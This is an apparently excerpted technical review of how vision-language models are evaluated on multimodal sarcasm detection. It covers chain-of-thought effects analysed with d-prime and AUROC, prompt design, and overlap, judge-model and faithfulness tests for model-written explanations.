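A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write its own text before answering, whereas demonstrations add other people's answers to the prompt. For the bleak photo, a model that has just written "the author is disappointed by the view" is likely to answer "Yes", while one that has written "the author admires the coast" is likely to answer "No".

Many different texts could come before the verdict. If *r* stands for one of them, the overall chance of a "Yes" after reasoning is

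P(Yes) = Σ P(*r* | post) × P(Yes | post, *r*)

where the sum runs over every text the model might write. With deterministic decoding, the model writes only one of these texts, so an early misreading stays in the input and can influence everything after it.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues used the five steps shown earlier, from describing the image to giving a verdict. Their prompt also tells the model it is an expert in multimodal sarcasm detection and limits each step before the verdict to one sentence. Their zero-shot prompt contains only the question, so the two prompts differ in more than the reasoning. Asking for the author's message also assumes there is one. A mismatched caption describes a different photo, so the model has to make up a reason for the pairing, and sarcasm is an obvious one.

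### More "yes" answers or better judgement

The table shows how written reasoning changed the results on the main set. It leaves out Phi-3.5-vision, which gave too few readable replies.

| Model | Right on sarcastic | Right on mismatched | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% → 65.4% | 98.0% → 39.9% | 52.9% → 53.3% | 0.63 → 0.14 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% → 56.9% | 96.7% → 58.7% | 53.5% → 57.8% | 0.58 → 0.39 |
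| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% → 70.8% | 99.3% → 61.5% | 56.6% → 66.2% | 1.37 → 0.84 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% → 96.7% | 85.9% → 29.9% | 74.2% → 63.3% | 1.39 → 1.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6% → 90.3% | 86.3% → 14.3% | 86.5% → 52.3% | 2.20 → 0.23 |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, helps to separate a shift in the default answer from a loss of discrimination. It comes from signal detection theory:

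*d*′ = *z*(share of sarcastic captions called sarcastic) − *z*(share of mismatched captions called sarcastic)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model's scores for the two kinds of caption follow normal curves of equal width, *d*′ is the distance between their centres. Moving the threshold for "Yes" then doesn't change *d*′, and a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of caption has a *d*′ of 0.

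Reasoning first mostly changed InternVL2.5's default answer from "No" to "Yes". It labeled about 5% of these captions sarcastic without reasoning and 63% with it, while its accuracy hardly changed. Its F1 rose from 14.0% to 58.9%, but random guessing with the same shares of "Yes" answers would have raised it from about 9% to 56%.

LLaVA's accuracy fell by 11 points, but its *d*′ barely changed. The reasoning may have pushed its threshold too far towards "Yes", which would explain most of the fall.

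After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model in the zero-shot test, could no longer tell sarcastic captions from those that merely mismatched their images. It called 86% of the mismatched captions sarcastic, but only 27% of the literal ones, which fit their images. The benchmark was built to detect this confusion between mismatch and sarcasm.

When asked to reason first, Qwen2.5-VL gained almost ten points, reaching 66.2% accuracy, because it stopped answering "No" to nearly everything. A better threshold alone would have raised its accuracy to at least 77.6%.

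These gains mostly disappeared on other data. On the version built from MMSD2.0's test split, all six models were less accurate with reasoning, including Qwen2.5-VL (65.2% to 60.5%) and Qwen3-VL-32B (87.6% to 60.2%). Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tested four models on a 100-image version built from SarcNet. Three did worse with reasoning, but InternVL2.5 showed the clearest benefit in the study, with accuracy rising from 59.5% to 68.2% and paired accuracy from 19% to 43%.

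Reasoning did not make the models less sensitive to superficial cues either. Adding a false claim about visible text to the mismatched captions cut LLaVA's accuracy on them from 29.9% to 0.1%. In one example, three models wrote that the added words "Yeah, right." showed scepticism or dismissal, and then answered "Yes".

A model's answer also does not always follow from the reasoning before it. Qwen2.5-VL described the humorous contrast of a businessman relaxing on a beach and still answered "No". When the researchers added "lol" to the caption, it answered "Yes".

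### Whether reasoning weakens the signal

AUROC for distinguishing sarcastic captions from mismatched ones fell for every model when it was asked to reason before answering. Mukhametsharip and colleagues conclude that reasoning changed the scores, not just the threshold, and partly weakened the separation between the two kinds of caption.

Another possibility is that the scores became a worse measure. Once a model has written that the author is mocking something, the probability of "Yes" may be close to 1, and small differences between such probabilities may have little to do with sarcasm. In the extreme case, every score takes one of two values. Let *r*₁ be the model's accuracy on sarcastic captions and *r*₀ its accuracy on mismatched ones. A random pair of captions is then ranked correctly with probability *r*₁*r*₀ and tied with probability *r*₁(1 − *r*₀) + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₀. AUROC counts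 a tie as half, so

AUROC = *r*₁*r*₀ + ½[*r*₁(1 − *r*₀) + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₀] = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) / 2

which is balanced accuracy. After reasoning, LLaVA had an AUROC of 74.8% and a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, and AUROC was the higher of the two for the other models as well. Their scores therefore still held some information beyond the verdict, though this does not show how much was lost.

Comparing two AUROC figures is a better test, because probabilities squeezed towards 0 and 1 should also make it harder to rank sarcastic captions above literal ones.

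| Model | Sarcastic against mismatched | Sarcastic against literal |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.9% → 63.1% | 82.6% → 83.7% |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.5% → 61.8% | 14.2% → 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.0% → 73.0% | 62.3% → 66.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.5% → 74.8% | 51.7% → 79.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93.5% → 73.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |

Four of the five models got better at ranking sarcastic captions above literal ones, and Qwen3-VL-32B hardly changed. Squeezed probabilities therefore cannot be the main explanation on this set. The loss is specific to mismatched captions, which suggests that reasoning led the models to read meaning into an accidental clash. Results on the test split are less clear, because scores against both mismatched and literal captions fell for all six models. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 19 points against mismatched captions and 8 against literal ones.

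Even if AUROC is lower after reasoning, the model's weights are unchanged, and an evaluator can still compute the zero-shot score. The evaluator could also estimate the sum given earlier by sampling perhaps 20 reasoning texts per post and using the share that end in "Yes" as the score. That share could rank the posts even if every answer sounded certain.

### Replies that went missing

A longer reply can fail to end in a clear "Yes" or "No" in more ways. Mukhametsharip and colleagues do not report how many replies they excluded for this reason, but readers can work out some of the counts from the published percentages.

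Phi-3.5-vision's apparent drop from 74.5% to 55.2% accuracy with reasoning is no evidence about reasoning, because the second figure probably covers only 67 of the main set's 1,000 images. The model's other results with reasoning include 35.8%, 74.6%, 73.1%, 19.4% and 16.4%, which are 24, 50, 49, 13 and 11 out of 67. The confidence interval for its grouped accuracy, 9.0% to 25.4%, is also about as wide as 67 images would give. The interval for its paired accuracy is narrower and would fit about 250 images, so the exact number is uncertain. If it was 67, the model's accuracy over the whole set could be anywhere from 4% to 97%, depending on the other 933 images.

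A similar calculation suggests that the SarcNet results with reasoning cover 68 of 100 images for LLaVA, 36 for Idefics2 and 96 for InternVL2.5. On the main set, the intervals for LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B are about as narrow as 1,000 images would give, so missing replies cannot explain the large changes in those three models.

### The choice of steps

All of these results come from one prompt template, and work on text-only sarcasm shows that the template matters. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared direct questions, a general chain-of-thought prompt and a sarcasm-specific "chain of contradiction" prompt. The last of these has the model identify the surface sentiment of the text, then the writer's true intention, and then whether the two match. The table gives the average macro-F1 over four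 datasets.

| Model | Direct question | General reasoning | Chain of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 55.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 43.2% | 42.1% | 41.3% |

Asking for reasoning first lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points with the general prompt but raised it by 3 with the other, so testing only the general prompt would have suggested that reasoning harms sarcasm detection. Mukhametsharip and colleagues adapted their prompt from a chain that included a step on sentiment, which they replaced with questions about meaning and intention. An obvious variant to test would restore the sentiment step. Another is the three-step chain of perception, decoding and reasoning that Saha and Suresh (2025) designed for sarcasm in videos in *MUStReason*.

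The chain of contradiction may not transfer well to captioned photos. Its last step has the model treat a text as probably sarcastic if sentiment and intention do not match, and a similar rule about captions and images would produce the same error that Qwen3-VL-32B made. Even on plain text, Yao and colleagues found that this method mislabeled sincere texts as sarcastic more often than it missed sarcasm.

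The two small open models gained nothing from either chain. Llama 3-8B improved to 59.9% with majority voting, in which it classified each text several times using different random sets of cues, such as punctuation or emotional words. Its direct answers had an accuracy of about 54% but a macro-F1 of only 45%, which suggests that it strongly favoured one label. The voting may have helped mainly by correcting that bias.

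*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other language models on six text datasets. Few-shot prompts did better with plain answers than with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that sarcasm detection is intuitive and holistic and does not proceed in logical steps. Yao and colleagues tested that idea by comparing prompts and found no clear evidence either way. GPT-4o's results suggest a simpler explanation, that some chains include unhelpful questions.

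### Examples that contain reasoning

A few-shot prompt can also show the model how to reason, by including an explanation with each solved example. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* on two other subjective tasks, labelling the emotions and the moral values in short texts. Experts wrote the explanations for up to 15 examples per prompt. These explanations greatly helped the smallest model with emotions but gave little or no benefit otherwise.

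The team then attached the reasoning and labels in the demonstrations to the wrong texts. The larger models' answers with these scrambled demonstrations matched their normal answers more closely than their normal answers matched the correct labels. The models appear to have relied on their priors about emotions and morality regardless of the demonstrations. The test used only 100 texts per task, and the models are now old.

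Huang and colleagues found something similar with questions about images. They gave models trained to reason demonstrations that contained either answers alone or answers with explanations. On M³CoT, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, adding explanations to eight demonstrations raised LLaVA-CoT's accuracy from 42.3% to 51.0%. But the model scored 56.3% with no demonstrations, so the explanations recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding demonstrations.

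The quality of the explanations in the demonstrations made little difference. The models normally wrote these explanations. Huang and colleagues tried basing them on correct reference explanations instead, removing the examples that the model had got wrong, and doing both. None of these changes altered VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. If sarcasm prompts work the same way, careful explanations of each joke would help mainly by showing the model what form its reply should take.

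### Reasoning about a question with no single answer

Accuracy against a single label may be the wrong test for reasoning about sarcasm, because a model that considers several readings of a post could be better at predicting how readers will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined this with text-only models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. The prompts told the models to consider possible disagreement and estimate what share of annotators would choose a given label when judging hate speech, emotions, or which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

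Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, and tested the chat models with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The R1 models had learned to write long reasoning by training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On posts where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, chain-of-thought prompts brought the chat models' estimates of the annotators' split closer to the real one in 70% of comparisons. The R1 models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely helped.

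To see why, the researchers read 40 cases where the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model's response focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response took account of people from different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the R1 model's approach. On a random sample of posts, where annotators mostly agreed, the R1 models' estimates were closer in 62% of comparisons.

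These results are relative, and the estimates for the divided posts were still poor. Between one third and two thirds of readers chose a given label on these posts, so always answering "50%" would never be off by more than 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the error was at least 19 points on every dataset, with or without reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt may have helped only by making the estimates less extreme, without better identifying what readers disagree about.

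### Models trained to reason about sarcasm

Some newer models are trained to write reasoning without a special prompt. *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compared two versions of the open model Qwen3-Omni-30B on video clips with sound, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The reasoning version had the higher macro-F1 on both English clips (63.1% against 60.8%) and clips of Chinese stand-up comedy (64.5% against 61.2%).

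The gains are well within the margin of error for test sets of about 180 and 400 clips. They also came entirely from the sarcastic class. On the Chinese clips, F1 rose from 57.6% to 64.9% for "sarcastic" and fell slightly for "not sarcastic", and the English results show the same pattern. These figures could result from the model answering "sarcastic" more often, as InternVL2.5 did with captions.

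Training on the task made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues had the thinking model write eight analyses of each training clip, covering the words, the sound and the picture. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the analyses that reached the correct label. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels, the required format and evidence that a separate model judged to be present in the clip.

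| | English clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 54.6% | 52.2% |
| After training on written analyses | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 72.1% | 77.1% |
| Support vector machine trained on labels | 70.1% | 73.7% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its 30-billion-parameter teacher. But a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier that produces no written reasoning, came within two points of the smaller model on the English clips and four on the Chinese ones (last row). Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how each dataset is labelled. Training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the labels alone would show what the written analyses add, but the stage-by-stage comparison does not include this test.

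Tests across languages suggest that part of what the model learned was more general. Training only on analyses of Chinese clips raised its score on English clips by 9 points over zero-shot, to 63.7%, compared with a 14-point gain from training on English analyses. Training on English analyses raised its score on Chinese clips by 7 points, compared with 18 from Chinese analyses. Some of the gain that carried over could still come from correcting a tendency to answer "sarcastic", because the untrained model was much better on sarcastic clips than on sincere ones in both languages.

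## Scoring the explanations that models write

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so some researchers also ask it to explain the irony. An explanation is harder to score than a verdict because many different wordings can be equally good. Evaluators may want to know three things about it:

- **Does it name the point of the irony?** For the parking post, it should mention that the car blocks a disabled space and that the praise is therefore mockery.
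- **Does it resemble a reference text?** The reference is an explanation that a person wrote for the same post.
- **Does it report what drove the model's verdict?** Researchers call this faithfulness.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model might label the parking post sarcastic because people often use "gold star" mockingly, but explain the sarcasm by citing the disabled space. That explanation would name the point of the post but would not be faithful, because it omits the model's actual reason for the label. Liang and colleagues also separate explanations that only paraphrase a joke from those that identify the conflict, comparison or target that makes it work.

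### What the automatic scores measure

BLEU is the share of the model's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. BLEU-1 counts single words, BLEU-2 adds two-word phrases, and both penalise answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE also measures how much of the reference the answer covers. ROUGE-L measures this using the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. METEOR counts synonyms as matches and gives more weight to coverage.

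CLIPScore needs no reference. CLIP converts the image and the text into two lists of numbers, and the score rises with their similarity. CLIPScore was designed for image captions, which are supposed to describe what is visible.

Suppose the human explanation for the bleak photo is "the author is unhappy because the view is only grey clouds". The table shows scores for two invented answers, each eleven words long, like the human explanation.

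| Answer | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| this praise is ironic since bad weather has hidden the scenery | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| the view is only grey clouds above the sea and sand | 64% | 56% | 55% |

The first answer explains the irony but shares only "is" and "the" with the reference. The second answer scores far higher, although it only describes the photo. CLIPScore would probably favour the second answer too, because irony isn't visible in a photo the way clouds, sea and sand are.

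### Closer to the image than a human explanation

Basnet and colleagues asked their seven models to explain 3,000 posts from the explanation dataset. They scored each answer by a difference:

ΔCLIPScore = CLIPScore(image, model's explanation) − CLIPScore(image, human explanation)

A positive value means that the model's text is closer to the image than the human explanation is. The last column below gives an estimate of how often this happened, based on the published means and variances and assuming that the differences are normally distributed.

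| Model | Mean difference | Variance | Closer to the image than the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | +1.97 | 27.3 | 65% |
| BLIP2 | +0.83 | 25.5 | 57% |
| PaliGemma | +0.76 | 16.2 | 57% |
| InstructBLIP | +0.58 | 27.7 | 54% |
| OpenFlamingo | −1.75 | 11.5 | 30% |
| Gemma3 | −2.06 | 46.5 | 38% |
| Qwen-VL | −7.14 | 25.5 | 8% |

With 3,000 posts, sampling error on these means is at most about a quarter of a point, so most of the gaps are real. But LLaVA's lead may reflect description rather than interpretation. The human explanations often include what the author thinks or feels, which no photo shows, so a plain description of the picture could score higher than they do without mentioning the irony. Basnet and colleagues do not report how such descriptions would score.

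An explanation that matched the human one would have a difference of about 0, so LLaVA's high positive score does not support the paper's claim that its explanations are the most faithful and human-like. The score also does not measure faithfulness in the sense used here, since the models had to explain the sarcasm whether or not they would have detected it themselves.

A low value is just as hard to interpret. Qwen-VL's score of −7.14 suggests that many of its replies had little to do with the picture, but a reply that discussed only the author's attitude would also lose points. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, while the models could write 100 to 256, so the score may not reflect the end of a long explanation.

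The prompts may also have shown the models the human explanations. The printed template has a slot labelled "Provided Explanation" after the image and the caption, and the paper lists "explanation seeds" among the contents of its prompts, but it does not say what filled the slot during the test. If it was the human explanation, the models saw the text they were being compared with, and overlap would partly measure copying. The models are unlikely to have copied the whole text each time, since an exact copy has a difference of 0 and every model's differences varied widely. They could still have copied parts of it, and only the prompts actually sent to the models could rule that out.

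Basnet and colleagues discuss word overlap but give no figures for it. They also report that all seven models scored zero on a further test based on "why" questions. These scores cannot be used to rank the models, and the zeros may be due to the scoring rule rather than the models.

Their main conclusion is that the models that classify well are not the ones that explain well. They attribute this to training, which they say prepared some models for yes-or-no decisions and others for describing images. The evidence for this is weak. Four of the seven models were about as accurate zero-shot as a constant answer would be, and these four include both the best and the worst on ΔCLIPScore. InstructBLIP, one of the better classifiers, is in the middle on ΔCLIPScore. Gemma3 does classify well and have a low ΔCLIPScore, but one model cannot establish a trade-off, especially when the score may penalise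 interpretation.

### Overlap scores and the length of the answer

Wang and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5 on the original MMSD, scored explanations by word overlap instead. They gave four models the 352 test posts of the explanation dataset, first with a plain zero-shot prompt and then with added knowledge. For the second prompt, an object detector listed the objects in the image and their attributes. ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, then supplied related ideas, such as "sickness" for "hospital".

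| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 8.3 → 9.4 | 14.5 → 16.3 | 26.6 → 29.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 9.6 → 14.2 | 7.7 → 22.5 | 7.9 → 30.4 |
| MiniGPT | 7.3 → 21.2 | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.8 → 16.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 → 8.9 | 10.8 → 14.2 | 25.1 → 28.7 |

With the plain prompt, InstructBLIP scored highest of the four models on BLEU-1 and lowest on ROUGE-L. GPT-4o mini scored lowest on BLEU-1 but was a close second on METEOR.

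Answer length may explain much of this. The references average 15 words, so a 100-word answer that contained every word of a typical reference would have a BLEU-1 of only 15%. METEOR penalises extra words less. Long answers would therefore produce low BLEU-1 with high METEOR, the pattern seen for LLaVA and GPT-4o mini.

A second study of the same 352 posts supports this explanation. In *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation*, GPT-4o mini scored 17.5 zero-shot on BLEU-1, three times its score in Wang and colleagues' test, and 20.7 on ROUGE-L, about twice its score in that test. Its METEOR score was almost the same, at 26.5. The model and the posts were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt, the settings or the scoring software. A prompt that produced shorter answers would have this effect. Overlap scores from different papers are therefore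 comparable only if the prompts and the scoring match.

The added knowledge raised every score, but this does not show that the models understood the irony better. Listing objects in the prompt can lead a model to mention more of them, and some will also be in the reference. InstructBLIP's METEOR score almost quadrupled, which suggests that the new prompt changed the form of its answers as well as their content. Adding unrelated objects and concepts would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

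The detection results are better evidence that the knowledge helped. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.3%. Always answering "not sarcastic" would also have scored about 60%, but the published F1 implies that LLaVA's balanced accuracy rose too, from 51% to about 62%.

### When people prefer the low-scoring explanations

Goel and colleagues also had 20 people rate explanations of 20 posts on a scale of one to five. The last column shows semantic accuracy, which is how well an explanation captures the post's intended meaning. TURBO and TEAM are small systems trained on the dataset's explanations, and the other three are general models given one example.

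| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Semantic accuracy, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.1 | 22.0 | 4.46 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 20.3 | 24.6 | 4.09 |
| TURBO | 57.1 | 53.1 | 3.80 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 3.69 |
| TEAM | 55.3 | 50.6 | 3.38 |

TURBO had more than twice the overlap of GPT-4o mini but a clearly lower rating, even though it had the advantage of seeing the annotators' note of the sarcasm's target. Among the three general models, the order by overlap is the reverse of the order by rating. The trained systems had learned how the dataset's annotators phrase things, which directly raises their overlap.

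With only twenty posts, small gaps such as 3.80 against 3.69 mean little. The averages also hide individual failures. One post complained that the safety netting at a baseball game was ruining the view, when the netting hardly mattered. TURBO stated this in five words. GPT-4o mini wrote a fluent explanation that treated the complaint as sincere, describing a fan who cared more about the view than about safety.

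Human ratings come closest to measuring whether an explanation identifies the point, provided the raters are asked a specific question. Desai and colleagues asked 25 people to rate fluency separately from adequacy. For adequacy, the raters chose whether an explanation justified the sarcasm, justified it weakly, was merely related to the post or was unrelated. With a single rating for "quality", fluent wording could make up for a failure to explain the joke.

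### Reading the reasons by hand

Researchers can also read explanations without scoring them. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* for four models that judged 500 memes, half of them hateful, and justified each verdict. Some correct verdicts had bad reasons. GPT-4o mini correctly called a racist meme hateful, but gave the harmless template as the reason and did not mention the racist phrase. LLaVA-7B justified a correct verdict on a misogynistic meme by quoting words that were not in it.

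In one example, a meme paired the words "family trip in Mexico" with a picture of a distressed immigrant family and a border agent. Qwen2's explanation described the people and noted that the phrase was humorous or ironic, but didn't identify what the joke was about or whom it hurt. The model still classified the meme as harmless.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal such cases. A few examples are enough to prove that they exist, but not to show how common they are. Chowdhury and colleagues report neither counts for each kind of failure nor a measure of whether two readers would classify the justifications the same way.

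The prompt may also have shaped the models' reasons. Chowdhury and colleagues call it zero-shot, but it included a sample reply that labelled a meme "non-hateful" because the meme contained no offensive content and appeared neutral. Several of the models' wrong justifications use nearly the same words as the sample, so a vague reason may be copied from it and reveal little about how the model interpreted the meme.

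### Models as judges

Hiring raters is slow, so researchers increasingly have another model grade the explanations. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human and model grading in *MuVaC*, using 224 sarcastic dialogues in Hindi. Five volunteers rated each explanation from 0 to 5 without knowing which system wrote it, and GPT-4o used the same scale. The first four systems in the table are trained for the task, and the last two are general vision-language models.

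| System | Human rating | Model judge | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuVaC | 2.82 | 3.36 | 44.7 |
| EDGE | 2.76 | 3.36 | 44.4 |
| MAF | 2.54 | 3.28 | 39.7 |
| MOSES | 2.51 | 3.24 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.18 | 2.43 | 21.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 2.57 | 1.97 | 20.1 |

Volunteers rated Qwen2.5-VL highest, but the judge ranked it fifth of six. Guo and colleagues write that MuVaC came second only to Qwen2.5-VL in both evaluations, but this is true only of the human one. The judge and the volunteers ranked the four trained systems almost identically. They differed on how the general models compare with the trained ones, and there the judge's ranking agreed with the word-overlap scores. This could happen if the judge was given the reference explanations and scored similar explanations higher, but Guo and colleagues do not say what it was given.

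A judge model may also give an answer a higher score for its structure. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked four small open models to explain satirical news articles. A structured prompt told the models to state what the narrator says on the surface, what the writer means and how the gap creates the satire. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's explanations of articles from *The Onion* received an average of 3.09 out of 5 from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, up from 2.19 with a plain prompt. But its score for identifying the real event or person behind the satire stayed at 2.28.

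Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour longer answers that use the requested vocabulary. To check the judge, three of them rated 50 explanations by one model. Their average rating correlated with the judge's at 0.68, but they had picked the sample to cover all five of the judge's score levels, which tends to raise a correlation. The three raters also agreed poorly with each other on explanation quality, with a reliability of 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed more on whether an explanation named the right target of the satire, with a reliability of 0.78.

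*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) introduced *HumorBench*, which gives its judge a narrower task. For each cartoon caption, the judge receives a short statement of the essential comic point and checks whether the explanation covers it. The explanation can use different wording, but it fails if it omits or contradicts the point. For the parking post, the point might be "the car blocks a disabled space". The judge must ignore extra details, so an answer that lists five possible jokes can pass if one of them is right. The method also needs several acceptable points for posts that readers understand in different ways.

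The choice of judge can also affect the scores. *GRASP* (2026) describes a sarcasm system built on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose written reasoning scored about as well as, or better than, that of the much larger Gemini-3-Pro. The judge was Qwen3.5-Plus, which is from the same model family as the system. The scoring hid which model wrote each explanation, but the judge could still give higher scores to a style it shares with the system. Adding a judge from another company would be a simple way to check for this.

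### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Human raters and model judges cannot tell from an explanation's text alone whether it reports what drove the model's verdict. When the model gives its verdict first, as in the memes study, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. It may still describe the cause correctly, or it may be plausible but wrong.

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the input that changes the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that vision-language models, even those trained to reason, rarely mention subtle cues in an image that bias their answers, and mention explicit cues in the text more often.

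Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, examined whether a model that mentions such a cue is also better at resisting it. They took 50 pictures for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly answered questions about the colours of shapes, then added marks pointing to a wrong option, and later a written hint recommending the same option.

| Misleading cues | Chose the recommended wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
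|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With both the hint and the marks present, the model's explanations more often mentioned what might have influenced it, but its answers were also wrong more often. For 35 of its 49 wrong answers, the explanation mentioned the hint but not the marks. Asking the model for visual evidence and any cues removed the remaining silent errors on 40 matched pictures, but it still chose the wrong answer on 39 of them.

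Two of the other three models showed the same pattern on shapes. On photos with altered colours, adding the hint increased both total errors and silent errors for all four models. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used a model to decide whether an explanation mentioned a cue, and its labels matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 checks.

A model's explanation may mention a cue that had no effect on its answers or omit one that did. The explanation can be checked against a known influence only after the paired inputs show that a cue changed the answers.

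Another method, CC-SHAP, compares the input a model relied on for its answer with the input it relied on for its explanation. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) applies it to vision-language models, estimating how much each word and image region contributed to each output. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the contributions were similar. For the parking post, a low score could mean that the verdict relied on "gold star" while the explanation relied on the painted wheelchair symbol. A high score shows only that the answer and explanation drew on similar input, so the explanation could still misdescribe how the model used it.

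Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on its explanation by changing the explanation. They used MuVaC, which writes an explanation and uses it to decide whether a dialogue is sarcastic. On dialogues from television shows, its F1 was 88.0% with its own explanations, 98.6% with reference explanations, and 77.3% when the researchers replaced the explanation's internal representation with random noise. The verdict therefore depends on the explanation in this system. A reference explanation largely gives away whether the dialogue is sarcastic, though, so the 98.6% is less impressive than it looks.

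The tests with misleading cues used questions with one correct answer, but evaluators could adapt them to sarcasm with the edited captions from *PragMatch*. They could take the mismatched captions for which a model changed its answer from "No" to "Yes" when "lol" was added, then count how many of its explanations mention "lol" and how many cite only a contrast between the caption and the photo. That contrast was already there when the model answered "No", so an explanation that cites only the contrast leaves out what changed the answer.

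## Which capability claims the scores support

Researchers use accuracy figures to support claims that range from a record of what one model did to a judgement that a model can moderate content. The table lists five such claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it assumes beyond the score | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| With this prompt, this version of the model gave the dataset's label for 60% of the posts | The script read the replies correctly, and missing replies did not change the total | The individual replies, the settings and the number of unreadable replies |
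| Model A is better than model B at this task | The lead does not depend on the sample of posts, the prompt or a default answer | A paired test, several paraphrases and the accuracy for each label |
| Open models can, or cannot, detect sarcasm | The tested models represent open models, and the labels represent sarcasm | Recent models of several sizes, several datasets, and checks for other causes of a high or low score |
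| The model understands irony | Its correct answers come from working out what the writer meant | Opposite answers when only the photo changes the meaning, and stable answers when only superficial cues change |
| The model is fit to moderate content | Its errors are rare and cheap enough on a platform's real posts | A trial with the platform's own rules, languages and mix of posts |

The claim about moderation does not depend on the claim about understanding. A filter could be useful to a platform without understanding irony, and a model that understands irony could still make too many mistakes for moderation.

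Even the weakest claim can be hard to check, because papers report different accuracies for the same system on MMSD2.0's test set. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built MuVaC, report 89.66% accuracy for a classifier they trained in *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*. Wan and colleagues list two versions of that classifier at 83.06% and 83.89%. Both papers give 80.96% for an older classifier called DIP, but Wu (2026), in *Focus on What You Need*, gives 85.32%. A lead of a point or two across papers therefore means little until someone runs the systems side by side.

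### When one model beats another

On the 2,409 test posts of MMSD2.0, Chen and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 78.5% for Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from 2024. Guo and colleagues measured 72.9% for GPT-5.4, a closed model from 2026. The 5.6-point gap is more than twice the margin of error, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain it. However, the prompts and the models' response tendencies also differed.

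GPT-5.4's published precision, recall and F1 must be averages over the two labels, because its F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall. These averages and the accuracy together determine how often the model was right on each label. The last column below is *d*′, which measures how well the model discriminates between the labels, separately from its threshold for answering "yes".

| | Labelled sarcastic | Right on sarcastic posts | Right on other posts | Accuracy | *d*′ |
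|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 97% | 55% | 72.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38% | 69% | 85% | 78.5% | 1.5 |

Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with the labels more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it may not be better at detecting sarcasm. GPT-5.4 classified two thirds of the posts as sarcastic, although only 43% have that label. Its *d*′ was still higher, which means that it separated sarcastic from non-sarcastic posts better. With the best possible threshold, a *d*′ of 2.0 corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and a *d*′ of 1.5 to about 78%. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user can change the default threshold.

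### Construct validity

Claims that a model can recognize sarcasm, rather than just predict a dataset's labels, require construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

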